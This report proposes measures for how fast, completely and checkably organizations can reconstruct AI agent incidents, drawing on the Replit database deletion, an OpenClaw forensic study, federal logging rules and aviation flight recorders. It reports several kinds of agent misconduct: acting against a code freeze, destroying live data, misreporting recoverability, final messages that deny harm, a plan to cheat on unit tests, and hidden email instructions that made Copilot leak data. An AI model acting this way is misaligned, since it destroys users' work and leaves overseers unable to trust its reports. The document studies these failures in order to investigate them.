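# Measuring how quickly and completely an organization can reconstruct an AI agent incident

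## What does it mean to reconstruct an agent incident?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts on the results. Companies now let agents write software, run servers, answer customers and make payments, and some of their actions cause damage. Reconstructing an agent incident means working out afterwards what the agent did, why, and under whose authority. The need for this is growing. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) searched the web for public reports and found 63 incidents from 2025 that met its criteria, and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Those totals include attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products and failures in developers' own tests; 72 of the 199 incidents did harm in ordinary use.

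An early case, from July 2025, shows what reconstructing an agent incident involves. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent nine days building a web app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from requests in plain language. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the app's live database despite his declared "code and action freeze". By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent's output also included a claim that recovery was impossible, but on 19 July Lemkin reported that Replit's rollback function had worked, as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounted. A day later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The lasting damage was modest. According to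 heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demo containing real data, and Lemkin estimated the loss at about 100 hours of work.

Within two days, both sides agreed that the agent had deleted the database. There is little public evidence about why it did so, and most of that evidence is the agent's own confession. Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during a freeze, and the agent agreed on every point in a reply that Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quoted at length. When Lemkin then asked why, the agent said in a later reply that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

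There are good reasons not to rely on this confession. Lemkin's first question already contained the answer. A model writing such a reply works from the text of the conversation so far and has no separate memory of what produced the earlier command. The agent was also plainly wrong about the rollback, which Lemkin could check. He told Fortune (2025) that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent's account. Other agents have given unreliable accounts too. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents and ran current models through them, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

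### The record an agent leaves

Better evidence has to come from records made at the time. A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, which some researchers call scaffolding, is the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and usually writes its log. A tool call is one request by the model to take an action, such as running a command or sending a message. In the Replit case, the model generated a line of text, and the harness ran it as a command on a real database.

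The transcript is the ordered record of one agent run: inputs, outputs, tool calls and any recorded reasoning. Recorded reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that the model generates while reaching a decision, before it acts. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) cite a test of an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests. They also warn that such text does not always match the process that produced the action. A full transcript therefore gives a strong lead on why the agent acted as it did, but not proof.

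To see what a transcript could add, consider four explanations that all fit what the public knows about the Replit deletion:

- The freeze order had dropped out of the input that the harness assembled, so the model never had it in view at the decisive step.
- The order was in view, but the model did not class a database command as a forbidden change.
- The model treated the live database as a development copy.
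- The model's input made all of this plain, and it went ahead anyway.

Something close to the first explanation has happened elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe a personal assistant whose user wanted it to propose emails for deletion but not delete them. The assistant lost that instruction when it condensed its context, and it deleted over 200 messages. In Replit's case, the exact input at the step before the command would immediately confirm or rule out this explanation. Recorded reasoning might distinguish the other three. Each of the four would require fixing something different, whether the harness, the wording of the rule, the labelling of the database or the model itself. The screenshots of the conversation that Lemkin published do not contain enough information to show which explanation is correct.

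### The causal chain

Investigators of air crashes and industrial accidents usually look for more than one cause. Ezell and colleagues do the same for AI agents, treating an incident as the product of a "chain of causes". Some causes come from how developers built the system and others from the circumstances of its use. The last is an error by the agent in observation, understanding, decision or execution. Ezell and colleagues note that these terms do not imply a human-like mental state. From here on, "causal chain" means the linked sequence from originating conditions, through the agent's decisions and actions, to the harm.

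The Replit chain has six links. The task comes from a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog. The written rule and the command come from heise online.

| Link | What happened | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Lemkin wanted a front end for a database of business contacts | Press report |
| Standing instruction | A project file, replit.md, barred changes without explicit permission, and Lemkin had ordered a freeze | Lemkin, with screenshots |
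| Shared database | Preview, testing and the live app all used one database | Lemkin; Replit's later fix fits |
| Credentials | The agent could alter live data from a development session | Masad |
| Command | The agent ran `npm run db:push` | The agent's own output |
| Loss | The live records were gone until the rollback | Lemkin and Masad |

Parts of this chain are uncertain. The task is known only in outline, because nobody has published the last request before the deletion. The substance of the instruction is well established, but some details are unclear. SaaStr links Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters to the freeze, while The Register quotes him on the warnings just after describing a different offence, creating a database of 4,000 invented people.

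The command is the most important link in the reconstruction and the least certain. Its name comes from the agent's confession. `npm run` executes whatever script the project's configuration defines under the name that follows, so the name alone does not establish what the command did to the data. The motive given in the agent's output, that the database "appeared empty", adds to the uncertainty. Either something had already removed the records, or the agent's query had failed or looked in the wrong place and the command did the damage. Timestamped database logs would probably show which. Wang and colleagues had no access to Replit's logs, and their rebuild of the incident used a different trigger, a test suite that recreates a table in the shared database.

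Replit was in a position to do better. Its documentation at the time, which The Stack quoted, described a rollback that covered database changes and the conversation with the agent, so the company evidently stored both in some form. NDTV reported that Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", but Replit does not appear to have published one.

### How this differs from an ordinary software failure

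Engineers have written postmortems for decades, and much of their craft applies to agent incidents. But a conventional postmortem can explain a failure by pointing to a rule in a program. Amazon's cloud division did this for its large outage of October 2025, in an explanation excerpted by Willison (2025). A clean-up process deleted a plan because the plan was many generations older than the one it had just applied, and the deletion removed every internet address for a regional service. An engineer with the code can read that rule and run it again. Such failures can still be hard to reproduce, since they may depend on the timing of several processes, but the rule itself does not change.

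An agent's choices don't follow a rule that anyone can read, and they can vary between runs. In one incident that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, which involved a wiki, the same model caused the harm in 12 of 30 repeated runs. An investigator who reran that incident once without seeing the harm would have learned very little, and even seeing it recur would not have shown which feature of the situation caused it.

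Speed and volume also make incidents harder to reconstruct. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (lifeof_jer) is a company founder's account of a coding agent that wiped a production database and its volume-level backups with a single call to the hosting provider. It took nine seconds, too little time for anyone watching to intervene. This is one person's account, but nothing in it is technically surprising. In the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, more than one person could read in a working week.

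Several parties may each hold part of the evidence. The nine-second deletion involved a coding tool from Cursor, a model from Anthropic, servers at a company called Railway, and the customer's own instructions and settings. The Replit case is simpler because Replit ran both the harness and the database, but the model apparently came from Anthropic, and heise online notes that Lemkin seems to have switched from a larger model to a smaller one. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers and the companies that deploy agents may hold system details and chains of thought that nobody else can see, while users may be the only ones who know which accounts and permissions they gave the agent. Even if every party kept perfect records, the reconstruction could still be incomplete if one of them declined to share.

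### Three measures

This report proposes three measures of how well an organization can reconstruct an incident: speed, coverage and whether anyone else can check the result. Digital forensics and accident investigation have long dealt with these concerns, but no published standard combines them into a score for agent incidents.

Time-to-causal-chain is the time from the first alert to the first account of the causal chain that later findings do not materially change. Requiring the account to hold up keeps quick guesses from counting. According to one news headline, an AI agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but Wang and colleagues note that the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. The headline's account was fast but wrong, so it would not have counted as the endpoint. The Replit agent's confession came even sooner, and nobody outside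 the company can say whether it should count.

Explaining an incident requires establishing certain events, links or properties. Completeness is the share of these that the surviving evidence establishes. It can conflict with speed. If Replit had published a postmortem in October 2025 that documented all six links from its own logs, engineers elsewhere could have learned a good deal from it, but it would have come too late for Lemkin, who had to decide on 19 July whether to believe that his data could not be recovered.

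Third-party verifiability is the degree to which an outsider can check the account without trusting the organization that produced it. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant: hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant give away confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. There is no particular reason to doubt the published description, but outsiders cannot fully check it. Ezell and colleagues found that the public advisories left out information an investigator would need to establish why the assistant complied: the activity logs, the reasoning traces and the details of Copilot's defences before and after the patch. Without this information, an outsider also cannot judge whether the fix was adequate.

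### Who needs the answer, and how good it has to be

The operator of an agent needs to know what to fix, which does not always require knowing the whole chain. Within 72 hours of the deletion, Masad had announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones. That change breaks the third link whatever the model's reasons were, but it does not address the second. SaaStr complained that the changes still did not enforce a code freeze, and asked the industry for audit trails from which compliance teams could learn "exactly what the AI did and why". A victim has a narrower and more urgent need at first, which is to find out what is gone and whether it can be recovered. Questions of liability come later and give the victim a stronger interest in evidence that the vendor does not control.

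Regulators want a causal account they can act on. A 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Ezell and colleagues quote, asked developers to report the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable", along with a root cause analysis. An insurer would care most about who authorized the agent's actions, since a loss that resulted from permissions the customer granted may fall under different terms from one that resulted from a vendor's defect. Safety researchers want to know whether the deletion reflects a tendency of the model that will show up in other settings, or an arrangement of databases that would have led almost any agent to make the same mistake.

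As of December 2026, these groups have no agreed standard for how fast, complete or checkable a reconstruction should be. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues wrote that the EU had not yet explained how to conduct the root cause analysis it was asking for, or what information to base it on. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues found that public reports seldom give the model and its version, the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the tool output that came just before the harmful action.

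## What records does a reconstruction need?

An organization can produce the system prompt, the model version or the earlier conversation after an incident only if it was already keeping them. Investigators in digital forensics, the discipline of recovering and interpreting evidence from computers, faced this problem long before agents existed. Tan (2001), in *Forensic Readiness*, gave preparation two objectives, getting the most credible evidence out of an environment and keeping the cost of the investigation down. In 2004 Robert Rowlingson expanded the idea into ten steps for companies, starting with deciding which business situations would call for digital evidence. A company that skips this step will probably have only the records its software writes by default. *A Digital Forensic Readiness Framework*, which follows Rowlingson, lists staff training, secure storage and legal advice among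 the costs of preparation.

### What the forensic rules prevent

Some evidence disappears while investigators are still collecting the rest, so they use the order of volatility to decide what to copy first. RFC 3227, a 2002 guideline by internet engineers, puts the contents of memory and the list of running processes ahead of temporary files, followed by disks and then backups. An investigator who switches off a machine to copy its disk cleanly loses whatever was in memory, and restarting an agent is the equivalent mistake.

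A chain of custody is a written record of who collected each piece of evidence, when and from where, who has held it since, and what they did with it. When investigators collect a file, they usually also compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. SCL's *Forensic Readiness* (2004), an article for technology lawyers, explains that electronic evidence needs this care because people can easily delete, copy or modify it, and a court has to be convinced before relying on it. The custody record helps prevent disputes over what happened to a file between collection and the hearing. It cannot show whether someone changed an entry before collection, so tamper-evident logs are needed to address that problem.

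Several official documents set out these habits as procedures. SP 800-86, a 2006 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides forensic work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting, and has analysts work on copies so that a mistake doesn't destroy the original. The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 (2012) covers identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving digital evidence, mainly to guard against irreversible mistakes by the first person on the scene. ISO/IEC 27043 (2015) describes the whole investigation and counts readiness as part of it, whereas people commonly assume that an investigation starts with the alert.

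Under ISO/IEC 27037, a second examiner should also get the same results from the same evidence. This requirement applies to reading the evidence, so two examiners with the same transcript should extract the same tool calls in the same order, even though running an agent twice can produce different behaviour.

### What an agent investigation adds

Ezell and colleagues list the information that developers and the companies deploying agents should keep for investigators. The table groups their recommendations by the question investigators can't answer if a record is missing.

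| Record | What it contains | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs of every component | Inputs and outputs of each model, filter and guardrail, with timestamps and identifiers | Did the model fail, or the software around it? |
| Full model inputs | System prompt, user's request, web pages and tool results, as the model received them | Was the rule, or an attacker's hidden text, in view at the decisive step? |
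| System documentation and configuration | Model version, settings, change logs for prompts, harness and training | Had somebody changed the system, and could anyone run the same one again? |
| Tool information | Version, permissions, source of credentials, errors, state before and after the call | What did the call do, and who gave the agent the power to make it? |

A reconstruction needs a record of what each model received as well as what it produced. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it never observes all the error messages in the terminal. If the harness had dropped some of those messages, a log of only the model's outputs would make it look as if the model had overlooked them. Many systems also use a second model to check the first one's answers, and without the second model's log, an investigator cannot tell whether it missed the problem or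 never received it.

Change logs matter because the cause of an incident can lie outside the conversation. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A user's copy of the chat, even a perfect one, would not have contained the cause. A month earlier, an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI tentatively explained that several training changes that looked beneficial individually might have caused the problem in combination. Even with all its records, OpenAI could only narrow the cause down, and an outsider without the change log would not have known which changes to consider.

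Tool records cover what a tool did after the agent called it. An agent that works in a browser may leave a log of screenshots, but Ezell and colleagues point out that these may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a site's data policy in an earlier session. In the Replit case, the tool records would include the database's own log.

Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to contain redacted logs and the exact model and system version, with fuller records available to investigators on request. For severe incidents, they also recommend access to the same version of the model in the same runtime environment. They derived these recommendations from accident investigation and from how agents are built. Their one worked case, EchoLeak, relied on public information, so they have not shown that the full list would be enough to explain a real incident.

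### The OpenClaw study

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) gives a better idea of what an agent leaves behind. Gruber and Hilgert examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer, takes requests through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and can run commands, control a browser and send email. They installed it on a virtual machine, performed a series of actions, copied the disk after each one and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. They also read the source code to find where it was likely to store data.

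Their procedure has four phases for gathering evidence and a fifth for interpreting it. The investigator first identifies the agent's model, permissions and tools. The second phase covers the information available to the agent from memory files, daily notes and a profile of the user. The third covers communication, including which messages the user could see, and the fourth produces a timeline of actions. In the fifth phase, the investigator attributes each action to an origin by tracing it back through the transcript to a user's message, a memory entry, a scheduled job or the agent's own earlier reasoning.

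The transcript was by far the most informative source. OpenClaw writes it to disk as plain text, one entry per line. Each tool call has an identifier and its exact arguments, and a matching entry holds the output, a timestamp and an error flag. For shell commands, the matching entry may also include an exit code and a duration. Deleting a session only renames its transcript, so the evidence survives. A separate runtime log records many of the same tool calls, and a call that appears only in the log suggests that someone tampered with the transcript.

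The records are good evidence of authority, but they can mislead. Telegram messages carry the sender's name and account number, which helps establish who asked for what. OpenClaw can also start subagents, temporary helpers that take over part of a task, and a subagent's transcript lists the main agent's instructions under the role "user". An investigator who found that transcript first could mistake those instructions for a person's. The main agent's transcript corrects the mistake because it records the start of the subagent and the task it was given.

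Gruber and Hilgert grade each action as directly instructed by the user, derived by the agent from an ambiguous instruction, or initiated autonomously by the agent. If the evidence does not decide, they grade it as indeterminate. These grades are useful, though Gruber and Hilgert did not test whether two examiners would assign the same ones. The Replit deletion would have to be graded indeterminate, because nobody has published the last request before it. The scale also has no way to record prohibitions, so it would omit the fact that Lemkin had forbidden changes.

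The most serious gap is that OpenClaw doesn't store the model's full input at each step. The transcript marks where the harness condensed a long conversation, and session data sometimes lists which files went into the prompt and how many characters each contributed. That list may disappear or describe only the latest state. In an incident like the one where an assistant lost its owner's instruction and deleted over 200 emails, an investigator could see that the harness had condensed the conversation shortly before the deletions, but would have to infer what remained in the model's input.

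Records of the model's reasoning are also incomplete. OpenClaw saves whatever the model's provider sends back, and providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini send a summary and an encrypted version that the investigator cannot read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful, but what a provider releases still limits how well anyone else can determine why an agent acted as it did.

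An agent can also leave different records of the same request. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. An investigator who finds no scheduled job therefore cannot conclude that nobody asked for a reminder. Configuration files, credential stores and folder layouts stayed the same across runs, so an investigator can search for those with more confidence.

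These results come from one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system, and Gruber and Hilgert did not examine memory or network traffic. OpenClaw is probably also a favourable case, because its owner has the files. They compared their results with an earlier study of AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agents. The investigators in that study had recovered neither reasoning nor a structured record of tool calls. They had not considered either as a category of evidence, and AutoGen had by then phased out its runtime logging.

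### How the evidence disappears

Forensic guidelines rank evidence from ordinary computers by how soon it disappears. The table below lists agent records in a similar, proposed order. The OpenClaw entries come from Gruber and Hilgert, and the provider's retention period comes from Ezell and colleagues, who checked it in May 2025. Providers revise such terms, so an organization should rely on its current contract.

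| Evidence | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Model input as assembled | One step | OpenClaw never stores it |
| Register of subagents | 60 minutes from creation by default, sometimes less | Automatic clean-up |
| Runtime log | 24 hours, then until the next clean-up | A restart or a change to the log settings |
| Provider's copy of inputs and outputs | 30 days by default at Anthropic; none under a zero-retention contract | The provider's policy |
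| Instruction and memory files | Until the next edit | The user or the agent |
| Model version | Until retirement | The provider |
| Transcript | Indefinitely | Somebody removing the file |

The order matters for the runtime log because OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours when it starts. If an agent misbehaves on Friday evening and its owner notices on Monday, the owner might naturally restart the agent. That would erase Friday's log, along with the means of checking the transcript for tampering. Copying the log folder before restarting takes a few seconds.

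Repairs can also destroy evidence. The obvious fix after an incident is to tighten the agent's instructions, but doing so in the original file overwrites the wording the agent had worked from. OpenClaw keeps backups of its main settings file, but its transcript preserves old text from the instruction files only where the agent had read or edited them with a tool. Similarly, many agents search an index of company documents, and once someone updates a document and the software rebuilds the index, the same query may return something else. An organization can avoid this problem by logging the retrieved passage itself, because the document's name leads only to its current contents.

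Under a zero-retention contract, which OpenAI and Anthropic both offered to approved customers in 2025, the provider stores nothing by default. A customer that runs its own harness can still keep every input and output for a reconstruction, because they all pass through the harness, but it cannot keep reasoning that the provider never sent. A customer in Lemkin's position, using a vendor's harness and the vendor's choice of model, depends on two other companies' retention policies and may not know either.

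Once a provider withdraws a model version from service, outsiders can no longer replay an incident on the model that caused it, although the transcripts survive. Only the provider can still do so, and only if it kept the weights.

### Privacy and cost

Organizations cannot simply keep every record. OpenClaw's files include private conversations and the images and voice notes that people send to the assistant. They also include passwords and access keys, so an investigator's copy of the folder is a security risk. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets organizations keep personal data only for as long as the purpose requires, and a vague expectation that logs might someday be useful is a weak purpose.

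Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, and keeping them longer if an investigation becomes necessary. This works only if somebody notices the incident before the logs are deleted. With a 30-day period, an operator who discovers on day 31 that an agent has been sending out customer data has lost the provider's record of the first day. Ezell and colleagues would therefore keep logs longer where an agent handles financial decisions or has access to users' accounts, even if nobody has reported a problem. They also recommend anonymized user identifiers and strict conditions for zero-retention contracts. These measures don't remove the conflict between privacy and investigation, because the conversations most useful to an investigator are often the ones users would least like a company to keep.

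How much storage a log needs depends a good deal on how the harness writes it. At each step a model typically receives the whole conversation so far, so saving every input in full means saving the early parts again and again. In a run of 200 steps that each add 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the final conversation contains 100,000 tokens, or about 400 kilobytes of text. The 200 inputs add up to 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or roughly 10 million tokens and 40 megabytes. A service with a million such runs a day would store 40 terabytes daily if it saved every input in full, but 400 gigabytes if it saved each piece of text once and recorded which pieces made up each input. The smaller log still allows an exact reconstruction, as long as the harness also records every condensation and its result.

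Sorting logs by use reduces storage costs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a reference design for logging in August 2026. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports that the design separates data that analysts must be able to search immediately, data they can retrieve from cheaper storage, and evidence that needs unalterable storage. CISA also warns that a fully connected log source can still be useless if entries arrive late, lack key details or survive only as summaries. Agents that condense their own history, for example, can leave only summaries.

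### A precedent for grading logs

Agent logs have no agreed grades. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on AI safety research, include auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and note that the practices behind the ten vary considerably in maturity. For ordinary computer logs, however, the US government has had a grading scheme since August 2021. It followed the SolarWinds intrusion, in which attackers entered government networks through a compromised software update. Young (2021), in *Improving the Federal Government’s Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents*, a memorandum usually known as M-21-31, ranked types of log by their value for detecting threats and defined four tiers:

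- EL0, not effective: the agency meets the most critical requirements only partially or not at all.
- EL1, basic: it meets the most critical ones, with a deadline of August 2022.
- EL2, intermediate: it also meets those of intermediate importance, by February 2023.
- EL3, advanced: it meets all of them, by August 2023.

For most types of log, agencies had to keep 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage.

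GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, found that only 3 of 23 agencies had reached the top tier for event logging by the final deadline. Another 3 were at EL1 and 17 were at EL0. The three that reached the top tier were the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited work they had begun before the memorandum, according to FedScoop's *Only 3 agencies have hit deadline for cyber event logging standards*. Agencies told GAO that a lack of staff and technical difficulties with logging were among the obstacles to their incident response.

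The 17 EL0 ratings don't distinguish agencies that logged almost nothing from agencies that met nearly all the requirements, because M-21-31 put an agency at EL0 if a single component missed part of the most critical requirements. A count of individual systems is more informative. OPM OIG (2025), the inspector general of the federal personnel office, examined 55 systems and found that 19 did not meet EL1, more than three years after the deadline for that tier. The office failed by GAO's measure, although about two thirds of its systems met EL1.

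In May 2026 the government rescinded M-21-31 through *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), on the grounds that keeping vast amounts of data without a clear use had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) adds that agencies had needed new tools just to make sense of what they collected. All 19 of GAO's recommendations on event logging were still open at the time.

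The replacement has five levels, from 0 to 4, and grades each system separately on five elements, including how many of its assets produce usable logs and how long those logs are kept. A system's overall level is its lowest grade on any element, and agencies report what share of their systems is at each level. To reach Level 1, an agency must have the required logs for at least half of a system's hardware and software, and Level 3 requires 90 percent. The retention rules are slightly inconsistent. Vought's minimum requirements call for logs that stay searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, but the grading table requires this only at Level 4, and agencies only have to reach Level 3. The deadline for Level 1 is 18 December 2026, based on the publication date that *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) gives for CISA's design.

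The new scheme's percentages suit agents better than the old all-or-nothing tiers, but what the government asked agencies to log would have to change. M-21-31 covered database queries and changes to a database's structure, which could show what the Replit agent's command did. But neither memorandum covers the input that a model received. In a case like Replit's, an agency with top marks under either scheme could document the command and the loss and still have no evidence of whether the freeze order was in the model's input when it issued the command.

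## What do flight recorder rules require?

Airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as airspeed and the position of the control surfaces. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation, radio calls and background sounds such as alarms and engine noise. The US government's logging rules grade how much of a system produces logs. Recorder rules go further and specify what the record contains, how often the device samples each quantity, how long it keeps the data and what conditions the device must survive. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the worldwide standards. National and regional regulators, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), write them into law.

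### Contents, survival and checks

US rules list 88 parameters that the data recorder of a modern airliner must store, up from 29 before 2002. The rules set a range, accuracy and sampling interval for each. The recorder must record vertical acceleration eight times a second, since the peak of a hard landing passes quickly, but one reading a second is enough for airspeed. It must keep at least the last 25 hours of data.

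The recorder's memory sits in a protected case. Under ED-112A, a specification from the European standards body EUROCAE, manufacturers test the case against an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in flames at 1,100 °C, and the water pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres. A beacon on the recorder emits pings that searchers can detect under water. Older beacons lasted 30 days, and EASA drafted rules that raise this to 90. The draft would also require an additional low-frequency beacon on large aeroplanes that fly far from shore, unless they can automatically report where a flight ended to within six nautical miles.

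According to SKYbrary's *Flight Data Recorder (FDR)*, US rules do not let a single combined unit serve as both of an airplane's recorders. A helicopter may carry one combined unit if no single electrical failure can disable both functions.

A broken recorder can go unnoticed for months because nobody needs it on an ordinary flight. Airlines check its built-in test before the first flight of the day and read out the recording about once a year. Technicians confirm that the recording covers the full duration, measure the error rate, and convert the data from one complete flight into ordinary units to see whether every parameter makes sense.

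### The lost audio of Flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit came off Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, at about 14,830 feet as the aircraft climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The voice recorder was undamaged and had worked as designed, but it held nothing from the flight. It stored only the latest two hours of sound and kept running while the aircraft had power, so it had recorded over the flight audio.

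The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the loss in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). The surviving audio began about 80 minutes after the panel came off, when the aircraft had been on the ground for more than an hour. The airline's manual required the crew to pull the recorder's circuit breaker as soon as possible after securing the aircraft. The crew did not, and the recorder had erased the audio from the flight by the time maintenance staff reached the breaker.

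The pilots and cabin crew struggled to communicate during the emergency. The captain and one flight attendant tried several times to reach each other over the interphone but could not. Without the audio, the investigators could not tell whether anything besides the noise caused the problem, so they did not know whether the remedy was better equipment, a different procedure or more training.

Investigators could still establish the main finding. The data recorder held 68 hours of measurements, and the undamaged metal around the bolt holes showed that four bolts had been missing before the panel moved. The investigators traced the missing bolts to Boeing's factory, where workers had opened the panel so that some rivets could be repaired. Boeing's procedure required a written removal record, but nobody had made one, and none of the door team staff on duty said they knew who had opened the panel.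 No flight recorder covers work done in the factory. An agent's transcript has the same limitation, because it starts when the run starts, and somebody may have granted the dangerous permission weeks earlier.

Overwriting mostly affects events that are less serious than a crash. A severe crash usually cuts the power, which stops the recorder and preserves the audio. After a near miss, the aircraft keeps operating and the recorder keeps running, so it can record over the audio of the event. According to the NTSB, overwritten audio has hampered 22 investigations since October 2018. Ten of them concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. In 2017, an Air Canada crew in San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and came down to 100 feet, passing over waiting aircraft. The recorder had overwritten the approach before the airline's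 officials learned how serious it was. Agent incidents resemble these near misses because deleting a database, for example, stops neither the agent nor the process that removes its old logs.

### The 25-hour rule

Cockpit voice recorders held 30 minutes of audio when they came into use in 1966, and US rules later raised the minimum to two hours. The NTSB asked for 25 hours in 2018. The change came through a 2024 act of Congress and the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), which took effect on 2 February 2026. Europe acted earlier, with the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/2338* (2015). In the table, "airliners" means aircraft that US airlines operate, or larger transport aircraft designed for at least 30 passengers.

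| Authority | Aircraft | Minimum voice recording |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Commercial, over 27,000 kg, built after 1 January 2021 | 25 hours |
| EU | Over 27,000 kg, first certified from 1 January 2021 | 25 hours |
| EU | Others that must carry a voice recorder | 2 hours |
| US | Airliners built from 16 May 2025 | 25 hours |
| US | Other aircraft of 27,000 kg or more with up to 29 seats, built from 2 February 2027 | 25 hours |
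| US | Other lighter aircraft that must carry a voice recorder, built from 2 February 2029 | 25 hours |
| US | Existing airliners | 25 hours by 16 May 2030 |

The aircraft from Flight 1282 is in the last row, so its owner has until 2030 to replace the recorder. In August 2026, the FAA confirmed in *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)* that it can enforce this date without writing another rule.

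Deciding on recording duration early saves money, according to the cost estimates. FAA found that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one in a new aircraft. Replacing the recorder in an existing aircraft costs about $25,000, or some $582 million across the roughly 23,300 aircraft that carry one.

Pilots' unions objected on privacy grounds, fearing that airlines or courts would use the longer recordings against crews. Some commenters predicted that pilots would censor themselves. The FAA replied that existing regulations bar it from using the recordings to impose penalties, but acknowledged that it cannot control what an airline does with the audio after the device is returned. Similarly, one company's promise about how it will use agent logs would not bind other companies that hold copies.

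A longer recording gives people more time to save the audio, but someone still has to stop the recorder. In 2002, the NTSB asked the FAA to make airlines do this, but the FAA issued advice instead. It issued advice again in July 2026, in a safety alert that *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026) traces to Flight 1282. By then, Alaska Airlines had extended the duty from flight crews to its dispatchers and maintenance controllers, so preserving the audio no longer depended on two pilots who had just been through an emergency.

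### Who investigates, and how fast

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, makes the state where an accident happened responsible for investigating it. The investigation is meant to prevent a recurrence and does not assign blame or liability. The states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the operator's home state, may each appoint an accredited representative, who can examine the wreckage, see the evidence and comment on the draft report. If the investigators do not accept a comment, the state that made it can have it attached to the final report. The manufacturer's home state and the airline's home state often want different conclusions, so each has a reason to check the other's claims.

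ICAO also requires the investigating authority to be independent of the aviation regulator. In practice, some authorities report to a transport ministry or to the regulator itself. IATA, which represents airlines, ICCAIA, which represents manufacturers, and the pilots' federation IFALPA complained about this in *Driving Safety*.

The investigating state must send a preliminary report within 30 days, or sooner if safety is directly at stake, according to IFALPA's *Publication of Final Reports* (2025). It should publish the final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise issue an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. Even the preliminary deadline is long compared with legal deadlines for reporting data breaches.

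States usually miss the 12-month target. IATA (2023), the airlines' trade association, examined 214 investigations from 2018 to 2022 and found that only 31 (about 14 percent) had produced a final report within a year. Another 58 took between one and three years. Even the NTSB, one of the best-equipped investigators in the world, took more than 17 months to investigate Flight 1282. Many investigations seem never to finish. IATA's *Closing the Investigation Gap* (2026) reports a completion rate of 63 percent for accidents from 2019 to 2023. These figures don't cover the 30-day target.

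ICAO's *From Numbers to Data* (2026) lists final reports for 28 of 35 accidents in South America (80 percent), compared with 36 to 57 percent globally, depending on the dataset. ICAO's regional staff had published a list of unfinished cases and contacted every authority responsible for one. They credit this effort for the result, which is plausible, but they give no figure from before it began.

Aviation still lacks an agreed score for the quality of an investigation. ICAO's audits check general compliance with Annex 13 but do not specifically measure timeliness or quality. IATA wants to add several measures, including the share of final reports published within 12 months and "completeness scores for final reports against standard criteria". These resemble time-to-causal-chain and completeness, but they were still proposals in 2026.

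### Recorders for ships, cars and robots

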